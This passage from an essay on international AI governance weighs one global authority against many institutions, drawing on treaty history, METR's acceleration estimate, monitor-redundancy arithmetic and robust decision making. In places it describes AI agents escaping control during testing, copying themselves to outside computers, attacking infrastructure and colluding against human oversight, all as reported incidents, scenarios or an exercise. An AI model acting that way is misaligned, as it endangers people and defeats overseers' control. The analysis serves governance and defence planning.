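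A global authority could reduce these dangers even if it had no power to forbid anything. Its inspectors could confirm that a large training run was what the owner claimed, and a hotline could let a government explain an accident before a rival responded. But an attacker could use the inspectors' register of chip locations to choose what to bomb. If a major member left and expelled the inspectors, its rivals would know where its main sites were but not what was happening inside them, and they might take the departure as evidence of a bid for dominance. A government that thinks it may want to leave one day therefore has a reason to keep some of its chips off the register, or not to join.

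## One institution or many: speed, error and single points of failure

Several institutions will probably share the governance of AI for years to come, whether states sign a treaty, form blocs or threaten each other with sabotage. Supporters of a single authority see this as a gap to close, but critics think it can keep one institution's mistake from becoming everyone's. The disagreement matters most if AI develops unexpectedly, because that is when a regulator's design is most likely to be wrong.

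### Lessons from trade, climate and landmines

Cihon and colleagues looked at how centralised and fragmented governance had worked in other fields. They found two considerations in favour of centralising, two against it and two that depend on the design.

| Consideration | Effect on the case for centralising | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | For | Environmental negotiators avoid measures that might conflict with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules |
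| Cost of taking part | For | Hundreds of environmental agreements each need delegates, reports and staff |
| Slowness and brittleness | Against | The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force |
| Breadth against depth | Against | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
| Forum shopping | Depends on design | Campaigners moved talks on landmines to a new forum and obtained a ban |
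| Coordination | Depends on design | Separate trade agreements merged into the WTO, but only after decades |

The main attraction of centralisation is power. The WTO requires its members to treat one another equally in trade, and its rules are powerful enough to influence treaties on other subjects. An AI authority might gain similar influence, though negotiators would then defer even to its bad rules. The WTO's influence could also hinder an AI treaty. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that had not joined it, but it predates the WTO, and negotiators who wanted similar restrictions today would worry about breaking WTO rules.

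Fragmentation makes it easier for institutions to work against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. No institution had authority over both the ozone layer and the climate, and governments took nearly three decades to correct the mistake. Something similar could happen with AI if a development agency gave countries powerful open-weight models while a safety agency was trying to restrict those models.

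Taking part in a system of many institutions also costs more. Each body needs its own machine-learning experts, who are scarce, and large companies can send people to every meeting while poor countries and campaign groups cannot. But a single institution gives lobbyists a single target, and Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic.

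Their greatest worry is that a central institution would be "slow and brittle". It would take years to set up, and might then be unable to adapt when the problem changed. The International Labour Organization, for example, struggled to reform its rule-making in the 1990s. If a flagship AI authority failed publicly, governments might lose confidence in later and better proposals. If it survived without achieving much, it could block a replacement. With several institutions, governance would fail completely only if all of them failed at once.

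Good design can make a central body less brittle. Its members could add separate agreements as new problems appear and write general principles that do not depend on one kind of technology. The renegotiation and expiry dates that help against misrule can also help here.

Forum shopping means taking an issue to whichever institution is most likely to give the desired answer. It helped campaigners against landmines, who were frustrated with slow talks in an existing weapons forum. But it usually helps the powerful. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, over the protests of poorer ones. The United States, Russia and China also did not join the landmine ban. That ban still saves lives wherever it applies, but a ban on a dangerous AI system that left out the United States and China would leave most of the danger in place.

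Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be better than fragmentation, but a badly designed one that became locked in could be worse. They recommend watching whether existing institutions contradict each other, coordinate or fill gaps. Their examples show how things can go wrong but not how often, because none compares two structures dealing with the same problem. They also point out that institutions such as the WTO may owe their power to the American support they had, in which case centralising AI governance without such support would achieve little.

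### Slow treaties and faster AI

In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26%. In the round of talks that began in Uruguay in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38%. Cihon and colleagues add that negotiations about a new technology tend to be difficult when a few states have most of it, or when companies know much more than governments, both of which are true of AI.

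AI progress has also accelerated since they wrote. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks investigating this at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI itself causes about 80% of the current acceleration.

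At twice the old pace, every month of negotiation uses up two months of progress at the old rate.

| Negotiation | Actual length | Progress at 1.4 times the old pace | Progress at twice the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 tariff cuts | 8 months | 11 months' worth | 16 months' worth |
| Uruguay Round | 7.6 years | 10.6 years' worth | 15.2 years' worth |
| Kyoto Protocol, until entry into force | 11 years | 15.4 years' worth | 22 years' worth |

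The table assumes a steady pace, which may be too optimistic. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounded, a "naive extrapolation" would imply superintelligence within a year. Even the 8 months of 1947 would then be a long time. However, METR studied one company, and much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it is unclear how far the finding applies to more complex work, although METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

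Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Companies might show such evidence to one inspectorate they trusted, but probably not to twenty regulators in rival countries. A central body could therefore learn about an acceleration sooner, even if it took longer to set up.

Both tariff deals belonged to the same trade regime, so the difference between them reflects more members and harder subjects rather than more centralisation. Regulators in a decentralised system can also be slow. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament passed it in March 2024, with most provisions due to take effect two years after it entered into force (Carnegie Endowment, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

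Governments have moved faster when their measures were not binding. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) credits small coalitions with responding to ChatGPT within about six months. Its examples include voluntary commitments by American companies, a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies, and the declaration signed at Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley. The declaration actually came eleven months after ChatGPT's release, which is still quick by treaty standards, but none of these measures could stop a company from training a model.

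A network of regulators could start work sooner than a central institution but might be slower to act in an emergency. Under the MIRI agreement, a Director-General could lower the compute cap immediately, whereas regulators in a network might need a new negotiation each time they wanted to act together. If danger arrives before states can ratify a treaty, only the network will exist, but the central authority has the advantage if danger arrives later and develops within days.

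### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer to spread out control of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because companies must turn each new method into products and people must then change how they work. Electricity took nearly 40 years to have a clear effect on productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around it.

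Narayanan and Kapoor mainly criticise non-proliferation policies, which keep powerful AI in few hands through measures such as export controls, licences for developers and bans on open-weight models. They consider these policies brittle because they rely on a single barrier. If someone leaks a model's weights or discovers a much cheaper way to train one, the barrier fails, and a society that relied on it may have neglected its other defences. In a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, they add that publicly available models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions delay access only briefly.

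They also see a danger in having only a few approved models. A flaw in one of them would affect every product built on it, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows. And if only a few companies can build the best models, only their researchers have the access needed to study how to make those models safe.

Resilience puts defences closer to where harm would occur. A model often cannot distinguish a salesperson's request for a persuasive message from a criminal's, but an email filter can check the message for signs of fraud, whoever wrote it. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences whether or not the customer used AI. These defences remain useful if AI progress stalls or a banned model escapes.

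In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan say that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. This is open to question, because advanced chips are a partial exception until training becomes much cheaper. The disagreement is therefore partly about how long that bottleneck will last.

Narayanan and Kapoor also favour polycentric governance, in which several centres of authority overlap and none controls the rest. Their example is self-driving cars in the United States, where federal, state and local officials all had a role. Cruise, which had a poorer safety record than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. But people notice a car crash, and it is usually clear whose car was involved. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still argue about the harm and regulators have been slow. A secret project that is losing control of its AI might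 be harder still to notice.

They divide resilience policies into four groups. Three should help in any future:

- protecting foundations of democracy such as a free press;
- building up expertise, transparency and international cooperation;
- preparing specific defences such as early warnings and protection for whistleblowers.

Policies in the fourth group, such as open-weight models and competing regulators, help if AI is a normal technology but might make superintelligence harder to control.

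Backup systems and early warnings are robust because they help in both kinds of future. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that polycentric governance is not robust in this sense. They recommend pursuing it cautiously and preparing to change course, but changing course is easier for some policies than for others. For example, governments can merge two regulators, but nobody can recall an open-weight model.

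Resilience also requires governments to pass laws, pay for defences and coordinate many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US government is bad at this. Schools, hospitals and small public bodies are especially exposed to cyber-attacks because they have few people to defend them. A country could reject strict limits on AI because resilience is better in theory, and then fail to build it.

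### How the 2025 predictions have held up

Narayanan and Kapoor made testable predictions, and their expectation of slow economic change has held up so far. In his criticism of their essay, Thompson agreed with them about jobs, citing average economic growth and American unemployment below 5%. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a blog post, rejects their overall view but describes them as closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035.

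They also predicted that AI would not forecast events such as elections meaningfully better than trained people. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls this prediction "baseless" and cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that AI had overtaken the median member of the public. The best human forecasters were still about 20% ahead, but the institute projected that AI would match them by mid-2027. These findings put the prediction in doubt but do not yet refute it.

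A similar prediction was about AI persuading people to act against their own interests. The post cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most debates. This does not settle the matter, because people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate. The post also mentions suicides linked to conversations with chatbots. These are alarming, but they cannot show whether AI is more persuasive than a trained person.

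The predictions about AI research have held up less well. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest, and expected its role in AI development to increase gradually. A doubling of the pace of progress is hard to call gradual, though it is not the sudden leap they rejected. They also expected AI to greatly surpass people in relatively few intellectual tasks. Mathematics now looks like one of those tasks. The post's example is an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and AI has since solved much more famous problems.

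The most important prediction for governance is that AI's risks come mainly from its use rather than its development. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 did so during testing, before any customer could misuse them. The incident weakens the case for leaving development largely unregulated, though it also supports resilience, because defences at the companies the agents attacked would still have helped.

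If the economy keeps changing slowly while AI research accelerates, governments could be in a difficult position. Most officials and voters would see few signs of an emergency, because the fastest changes would be happening inside a few companies.

### Networks and clubs

Kerry and colleagues want a "network of networks" for governing AI, modelled on the internet. The internet has no central governing body, and if one connection fails, data can take another route. They argue that governments could similarly work through many overlapping groups, so that a delay in one would not stop the rest. Some efforts would duplicate others, but governments would learn from the differences.

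Their best example is the G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI companies. Forty-nine other governments joined a group supporting it, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, then developed a system for companies to report their compliance. No single institution had to do all the work, and governments outside the G7 could take part without delaying the start.

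The comparison with the internet has a weakness, however. Extra routes make the internet reliable because a message needs only one open route, but a regulator trying to stop a dangerous project must close every route. A company that cannot train a model in one country can look for another, and having more jurisdictions gives it more chances to find a lenient one.

A Carnegie Endowment paper uses the term "regime complex" for a similar arrangement of overlapping institutions with no overall head. It lists four jobs for them: establishing the scientific facts, setting standards, sharing benefits and protecting collective security. Different countries can take part in each. Nearly all could help assess the evidence, for example, while only a few might be willing to accept strict inspections. The drawbacks are gaps, contradictions and forum shopping, and the paper treats the governance of cyberspace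 as a warning of how far major powers can diverge.

A club within such a system can still pressure outsiders. In 1989 the G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force to fight money laundering. It is not based on a treaty, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks then reduce their business there. The International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council later accepted its standards. The Carnegie paper suggests rating countries' AI rules similarly, to discourage companies from operating or investing where standards are low.

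This could work well against small countries that hope to attract AI companies with lax rules. It would do much less against the United States or China, which have their own capital, customers and chips. Rival groups could also publish their own ratings, and companies could then choose whichever list suited them.

### A registry of crisis plans

Many institutions also need to know what the others will do in an emergency. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and say little about how different organisations would respond together if prevention failed. He proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority, which would work as follows:

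1. An independent panel writes a set of crisis scenarios, such as an AI that copies itself to outside computers but has not yet become more capable.
2. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of power grids and other essential services, and government agencies each file a plan. It specifies what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. The registry compares the plans and looks for gaps and conflicts.
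4. The participants practise the plans, and the panel updates the scenarios after exercises and real incidents.

In the case of the AI that copies itself, a cloud provider might plan to shut down the affected computers once the developer tells it how to recognise the copies. The developer might plan to release that information only when a government asks for it. The government, in turn, might be waiting for the cloud provider to confirm an attack. Each plan looks sensible alone, but together they leave all three waiting for each other. A registry could reveal this problem before a crisis, when a phone call might be enough to fix it.

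Participants would need a reason to file honest plans. Mengesha suggests that good plans could earn lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Companies could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. He would start with registries within single countries or between allies, and make their procedures compatible so they could be joined later.

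The idea is attractive because states only have to disclose what they would do if a disaster began, without agreeing on how likely one is. But Mengesha warns that participants might file impressive plans they cannot carry out, or gain false confidence from scenarios that leave out the real danger. Companies or officials could also influence the choice of scenarios. A registry of everyone's crisis plans would be valuable to an attacker, which is a reason to restrict access and keep the most sensitive details elsewhere.

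### When nobody can recover

Resilience assumes that enough of society survives a failure to repair the damage and learn from it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that "it could only take one case" for a dangerous model to cause a catastrophe. If a superintelligent system took control permanently, or an engineered disease killed most people, good incident reports would be of little use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, fears that AI which improves itself could soon bring about an outcome of this kind. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

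Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements settled the question. They also expect an AI that misunderstands its instructions to fail at minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. They think researchers can treat deception as an engineering problem.

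The asteroid comparison also shows where they may be too confident. Astronomers could watch YR4 from a safe distance. Researchers can learn something about superintelligence from weaker systems, but they may not know whether people can control it until somebody has built it. If an AI behaved well only while it was weak, its success in minor tasks would be poor evidence that people could control it later. Mengesha takes a middle position. He thinks prevention should still come first for existential risks, but that even 99% reliable prevention is unlikely to contain every failure.

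Another objection is that fast AI progress could outpace all the institutions at once. Suppose five regulators each have a 30% chance of reacting in time, and their delays are independent. If any one of them can stop the danger, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

If all five must act, the chance is 0.2% (0.3⁵). If all five are waiting for the same evidence, they will be early or late together, so the chance is 30% either way. More regulators help a great deal against delays that have different causes, such as an election in one country or a lawsuit in another, but not if AI develops faster than any government can understand it.

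### Backups and chains

Whether one institution is better than many therefore depends on how many have to succeed. Extra institutions serve as backups when one success is enough, but when a single failure is enough to cause disaster, each extra institution adds another point of failure.

Several monitors can back each other up. Suppose three independent monitors each miss 20% of dangerous projects. All three will miss a given project only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). A single, better-funded monitor that misses 5% would be more than six times as likely to overlook it, despite being much better than any one of the three.

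The advantage disappears if the monitors fail for the same reason. They might all buy satellite images from one company, use the same AI model to analyse them, or believe the same wrong theory about how much computation a dangerous system needs. Suppose such a shared cause disables all three 10% of the time. They then miss

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.008 ≈ 10.7%

of dangerous projects, about twice as many as the single monitor. The three monitors are better only if the chance of a shared failure is below about 4.2%. Adding a fourth or fifth monitor would hardly help, because the shared cause accounts for nearly all the misses.

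People might also work less carefully if they know that others are checking. If each monitor missed 40% instead of 20%, the three together would miss 6.4% even if their misses were independent, again more than the single monitor. An organiser could test for this by secretly planting harmless imitations of forbidden projects and seeing which monitors found them.

More monitors also produce more false alarms. If each wrongly accuses an innocent project 5% of the time, at least one of the three does so about 14% of the time. A single alarm should therefore trigger an inspection, while sanctions or sabotage should require stronger evidence.

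Enforcement, by contrast, can fail if any one jurisdiction fails. Suppose three jurisdictions must all stop a certain kind of project, and each succeeds 95% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three succeed only about 86% of the time (0.95³). With ten jurisdictions, the figure falls to 60%. This is the weakest-link argument for a global authority, applied to regulators instead of developers. A single authority would do better than the three jurisdictions if it stopped such projects everywhere more than 86% of the time. However, a treaty that creates one authority on paper may still rely on three national police forces for enforcement.

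Shared causes have the opposite effect on a chain. If the three jurisdictions always succeeded or failed together, all three would succeed 95% of the time instead of 86%. Common training and procedures can therefore improve enforcement even though they make monitoring less independent. It makes sense for countries to enforce the same rule in the same way while looking for violations in different ways.

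### Weaker rules or fewer members

A bloc that wants strict rules may have to weaken them or lose members. Cihon and colleagues give the Paris Agreement as an example of weakening the rules. Negotiators avoided most legal obligations so that the United States could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States later left anyway. Smaller agreements are an alternative. The American-led Asia-Pacific Partnership obtained voluntary climate commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind, and some researchers think this helped.

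Suppose a strict bloc covers developers responsible for 60% of the world's risk from AI and reduces their risk by 90%, removing 54% of the total. A broader bloc with weaker rules covers 95% of the risk but only halves it, removing about 48%. The strict bloc does slightly better, unless its rules drive dangerous projects abroad and more than about 12% of the risk it removes reappears outside the bloc.

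Blocs should therefore be more willing to compromise on rules for projects that can move easily. But a compromise is not worth making if it permits a system that could cause a catastrophe. A bloc might do better to offer a country where these projects could move a share of the benefits, or more time to comply, than to change the limit for everyone.

### Dividing the work

These considerations point to different arrangements for different tasks.

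| Task | What success requires | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | One monitor notices | Several monitors with different methods |
| Testing models for hidden dangers | One tester finds the flaw | Several independent testers |
| Banning a potentially catastrophic system | Every relevant country enforces the ban | One rule with coordinated enforcement |
| Tracking AI chips | No chips disappear between countries | A common register with outside audits |
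| Protecting hospitals and power grids | Local staff respond quickly | Local control and shared warnings |
| Regulating everyday uses of AI | Regulators learn what works | Different national rules |
| Stopping an escaped AI | Many organisations act at once | A common plan, with local power to act first |

The case for central control is strongest where one country's failure would endanger all the others and nobody could undo the damage. It is much weaker for tasks such as regulating AI in hiring or education. Mistakes there can be serious, but countries can find and correct them by observing each other's results. Centralising these tasks too would give the authority more work and more power to abuse without making a catastrophe much less likely.

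One mixed design would combine a single set of limits with independent monitors. If a central authority misses 5% of dangerous projects and the three monitors with a shared weakness miss 10.7%, about 0.5% escape both, provided the two systems fail independently. Such independence is hard to achieve. If the monitors only check the authority's own register, a project missing from it could escape everyone. The monitors would need their own sources and the right to publish their findings. The MIRI agreement partly meets this need by letting the United States and China keep their own intelligence operations.

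Cihon and colleagues suggest a framework organisation with separate agreements that countries can join one by one. A country might accept incident reporting at once, chip inspections a few years later, and limits on training only if its rivals did too. The framework would provide common definitions and staff, and members could replace one agreement without dissolving the rest. But the countries whose participation matters most could join only the easy parts. Members could make access to chips or advanced models conditional on accepting the training limits, much as the Financial Action Task Force makes access to banks depend on financial controls.

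Governments could also begin with a network and keep a stronger authority in reserve. National institutes would test models and report incidents, a registry would compare crisis plans, and negotiators would agree in advance on what a central body could do in an emergency. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to prepare for a change of course, and avoids giving one institution sweeping powers before they are needed. But governments would have to train inspectors and register chips while people still disputed the danger that might justify these steps.

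## Testing an arrangement against many possible futures

People who disagree about the danger of advanced AI can still compare policies, even though nobody has forecasts reliable enough to settle the disagreement. They can list the futures that each of them takes seriously and check how every policy would do in each one. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) turned this idea into a method called robust decision making, which they developed at RAND, an American research institute.

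### Looking for the futures in which a policy fails

Traditional analysis starts with a forecast that gives each possible future a probability. Analysts then choose the policy with the highest expected value, which is its average result weighted by those probabilities. For example, a policy that scores 100 in a future with a 30% chance and 20 in one with a 70% chance has an expected value of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44. Anyone who rejects the probabilities can reject the recommendation, and the recommended policy may do badly if the forecast is wrong.

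Robust decision making leaves the probabilities until the end:

1. Analysts list the possible policies, the things nobody can control, the ways in which one might affect the other, and the standards by which different people would judge the results.
2. A computer combines these into hundreds or thousands of futures and works out how each policy does in each of them.
3. The analysts pick a policy that does reasonably well in most futures, and the computer searches for futures in which it fails.
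4. They revise the policy to deal with those failures and test it again.
5. When they run out of improvements, they work out how likely the remaining failures would have to be to justify a different choice.

They measure failure by regret, an idea they take from the statistician L. J. Savage:

regret = score of the best policy for that future − score of the chosen policy.

A score of 40 means little regret if the best policy would have scored 45, but a lot if it would have scored 90.

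Lempert and colleagues tried the method on environmental policy for the twenty-first century, using a simple model of a rich North and a poor South. Every policy with a fixed level of effort failed in at least one future. The team then tried requiring both regions to stop pollution from growing by 2010, whatever the cost. A computer search found a future in which cutting pollution in the South cost about ten times as much as in the past, and the target wrecked the South's economy. In the next version, the "Safety Valve", governments relaxed the target if the cost rose above 1% of output.

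The Safety Valve had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 futures. Nobody knew how likely those 51 were, so the team calculated how likely they would have to be for another policy to become the better choice. Each would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the other futures, giving the 51 a combined probability of almost 19%, compared with about 2% if all the futures were equally likely. People can argue about whether 19% is too high an estimate without agreeing on the probability of everything else.

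The team also asked colleagues to think of surprises that might make the policy fail. A sudden technological breakthrough weakened the policy most. Once the model included it, the bad futures had to be only five times as likely as the others, or about 12% in total, to justify a different choice.

Lempert and colleagues do not offer these results as advice on the environment. Their model had no education policy, for example, and RAND staff stood in for the people the policies would affect. The method cannot prove that one policy is always better than another, because the analysts may have left out a future that matters. Lempert and colleagues therefore think it safer to include an implausible future, which people can remove later, than to omit an important one.

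### Three policies in four futures

A small example with invented scores shows how this could work for AI. Suppose there are two uncertainties: whether advanced AI is hard or easy to control, and whether the major states cooperate or are divided. The choice is between three policies:

- A strict authority caps training, inspects data centres and punishes violations from the start.
- Distributed resilience relies on many regulators and strong defences, with few limits on development.
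- A staged agreement begins with a register of chips and reports of accidents, and gains the power to limit training once there is agreed evidence of danger.

The scores run from 0 to 100 and combine safety, the benefits of AI and freedom from misrule.

| Policy | Control hard, states cooperate | Control hard, states divided | Control easy, states cooperate | Control easy, states divided | Plain average |
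|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict authority | 90 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 45 |
| Distributed resilience | 30 | 25 | 85 | 75 | 53.75 |
| Staged agreement | 75 | 35 | 75 | 65 | 62.5 |

The strict authority is best if control is hard and states cooperate. If control is easy, the authority holds back useful AI for little gain. If states are divided, it binds only the states willing to obey. Subtracting each score from the best one in its column gives the regrets.

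| Policy | Control hard, states cooperate | Control hard, states divided | Control easy, states cooperate | Control easy, states divided | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict authority | 0 | 5 | 45 | 55 | 55 |
| Distributed resilience | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Staged agreement | 15 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

Minimax regret means choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here that policy is the staged agreement, which also has the highest average, although it is the best in only one of the four futures.

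The average treats the four futures as equally likely, but the staged agreement can rank first without that assumption. Suppose the future in which control is hard and states cooperate has probability *p*, and the other three split the remaining probability equally. The staged agreement then has the highest expected value when *p* is between about 7% and 65%. Resilience has the highest expected value below that range, and the strict authority does above it.

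A policy can have low regret and still lead to a bad outcome. If control is hard and states are divided, the staged agreement has no regret but scores only 35, because the other policies are even worse. In the worst future for the Safety Valve, too, even the best policy on the list led to a dismal result. Lempert and colleagues treat such a future as a reason to look for new policies. For AI, these might include better defences, or ways for hostile states to check each other's data centres without a treaty.

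### If the trigger comes too late

The staged agreement scores 75 in the first column only if its new powers arrive in time. If they arrive too late and the score falls to 20, its largest regret rises from 15 to 70. The strict authority is then the best choice under minimax regret, with a largest regret of 55. Resilience has the highest plain average, at 53.75, compared with 48.75 for the staged agreement and 45 for the strict authority.

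The staged agreement could lose almost half its original 75 points in that future because of delay and still rank first on both measures. It keeps the highest average as long as it scores more than 40 there, and the smallest maximum regret as long as it scores more than 35.

Minimax regret also has flaws, several of which Savage himself pointed out. It can give too much weight to unlikely disasters. If we add the late trigger as a fifth future, minimax regret favours the strict authority even if the chance of a late trigger is only 1%. People can also manipulate the result by misstating how seriously they take a future.

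Adding a policy that nobody would choose can change which policy wins. Suppose the trigger is late, and someone adds a hands-off policy that scores 0, 10, 80 and 85. It has the lowest average, but it does so well when control is easy and states are divided that the strict authority's largest regret rises to 65. Resilience's largest regret is still 60, so it now wins. Minimax regret is therefore more useful for finding a policy's weak points than for giving a final verdict.

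The result depends most on the scores. If someone thinks good defences would work fairly well even against AI that is hard to control, and gives resilience 60 instead of 30 in the first column, resilience's largest regret falls to 30 and its average rises to 61.25. The staged agreement still wins narrowly if its trigger works, but resilience wins on both measures if the trigger is late. The disagreement about 30 or 60 therefore matters more than most others, though the calculation cannot show which score is right.

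### Written scenarios for advanced AI

Many plans for governing AI follow one of three strategies. Under cooperative development, several countries continue to build AI but agree on safety rules and try to develop defences before dangerous abilities spread. Under strategic advantage, one country or a small coalition tries to build safe advanced AI before its rivals. Under a global moratorium, every country stops at an agreed limit until people know how to continue safely.

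Which strategy looks best depends largely on how hard alignment is and how soon AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world. If that takes more than 20 years, cooperative development has time to work and keeps the most options open. If it takes less than five, the temptation to race may be too strong for cooperation, so pursuing strategic advantage looks better, provided the winner can align its AI. If alignment is close to impossible, any winner would lose control, so a moratorium is the best choice unless there is enough time for research to find a safer way of building AI.

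This comparison assumes that governments could adopt whichever strategy they liked. In practice a moratorium is probably the hardest to agree on, and a failed one could be worse than none if it slowed only the most careful developers. A country that starts to race for strategic advantage decades early will provoke its rivals without gaining a lasting lead. It may also struggle to change course later, because rivals it has tried to beat have little reason to trust its offer of a moratorium.

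Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, present eight scenarios for the arrival of AGI. They wrote the scenarios after reviewing the literature and revised them based on 26 interviews with AI researchers and foreign-policy thinkers. They sort the scenarios by who gains power and by how many developers are at the frontier. They call the second measure "centralization", but it describes the development of AGI rather than its governance.

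| Result | Several developers | One leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | A coalition of democracies keeps its lead | American companies and their government lead together |
| Its rivals gain | The United States and China are equals in a new cold war | China uses AGI for surveillance and spreads its influence |
| Both lose power | AGI spreads to companies, criminals and many states | AGI systems work together and escape human control |
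| Development stops | An accident leads to a treaty | China fears falling behind for good and may risk war |

The treaty scenario is the closest to a global authority. A serious accident persuades the United States and China to restrict AGI and let international monitors into their data centres. Pavel and colleagues call this outcome a halt in development, but that overstates it, because the monitoring is patchy and both countries secretly continue at a slower pace. They also assume that the accident comes early enough and that AGI remains so expensive that only a few actors can build it.

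They do not test policies against the scenarios, but others could. An authority that relied on chip controls would do badly if chips and models had already spread everywhere. One that relied on Chinese cooperation would help little if China responded to an American lead by threatening Taiwan. A staged agreement would have its best chance in the treaty scenario.

The scenarios have clear limits as a test. Pavel and colleagues chose them for their impact rather than their likelihood, and judged the results mainly by their effect on American power. A reader in Nigeria or Brazil might have sorted them quite differently. The interviews were mostly with AI experts, so the scenarios may share their blind spots. All eight also assume that AGI is possible and would transform the world. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, offers five scenarios that range from a new "AI winter", in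 which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. The winter is a useful addition because a strict authority might lose support after years of limiting a disappointing technology.

### Four rehearsals of a crisis

Scenarios describe what might happen, while exercises also give some idea of how officials would react. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four two-hour runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the president on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future.

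In the first half, a huge cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The second half takes place a week later, when investigators confirm that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

What the participants wanted to do depended on whom they blamed:

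| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to block Chinese moves elsewhere, such as near Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| An AI that has escaped control | Work with China at once to lock down networks |

These responses are incompatible. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its help in shutting down networks. A wrong guess in the first week could therefore destroy the cooperation needed in the second. The participants were also more inclined to act aggressively if they thought another attack might follow, so they might not have waited for better evidence.

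They did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, which they called "no-regret" responses. These included protecting essential infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be infected, and preparing to disable dangerous robots. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends a more resilient AI industry, partly to deter conflict.

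The exercise suggests that a global authority should separate the first response from the question of blame. A treaty could require all members to isolate infected computers and share technical evidence within hours, while investigators from several countries looked for the source. Sanctions would have to wait for their findings. China might take those findings more seriously than a statement by American intelligence, but only if it had helped choose the investigators.

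Four runs are not enough to show which policy is best, and Smith and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They also slightly changed the scenario between runs. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. Nobody played the Chinese government, whose guess about the attacker might have mattered just as much.

### Agreements that change with the evidence

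Lempert and colleagues found that robust policies are often adaptive, meaning they specify in advance how they will change as people learn more. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a safety valve in climate policy. For AI, the valve would probably have to work in the opposite direction, tightening the rules when danger appeared.

AI companies already use triggers of this kind. Mengesha notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all promised stronger safeguards once their models reach certain levels of ability. But each company judges its own models, and the triggers cover each type of hazard separately, so a cyberattack that disabled a biological laboratory's safety systems might not set off any of them. Anthropic's policy also allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them. That may be reasonable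 for a single company, but if every company had the same rule, the least careful one could lead all the others to lower their safeguards.

A conditional treaty could make each state's limits stricter once the others accepted theirs, so no state would have to go first. But if the treaty depends on too many states, any one of them can block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and it never has. An AI treaty might only need to require ratification by the United States, China and the countries that make advanced chips.

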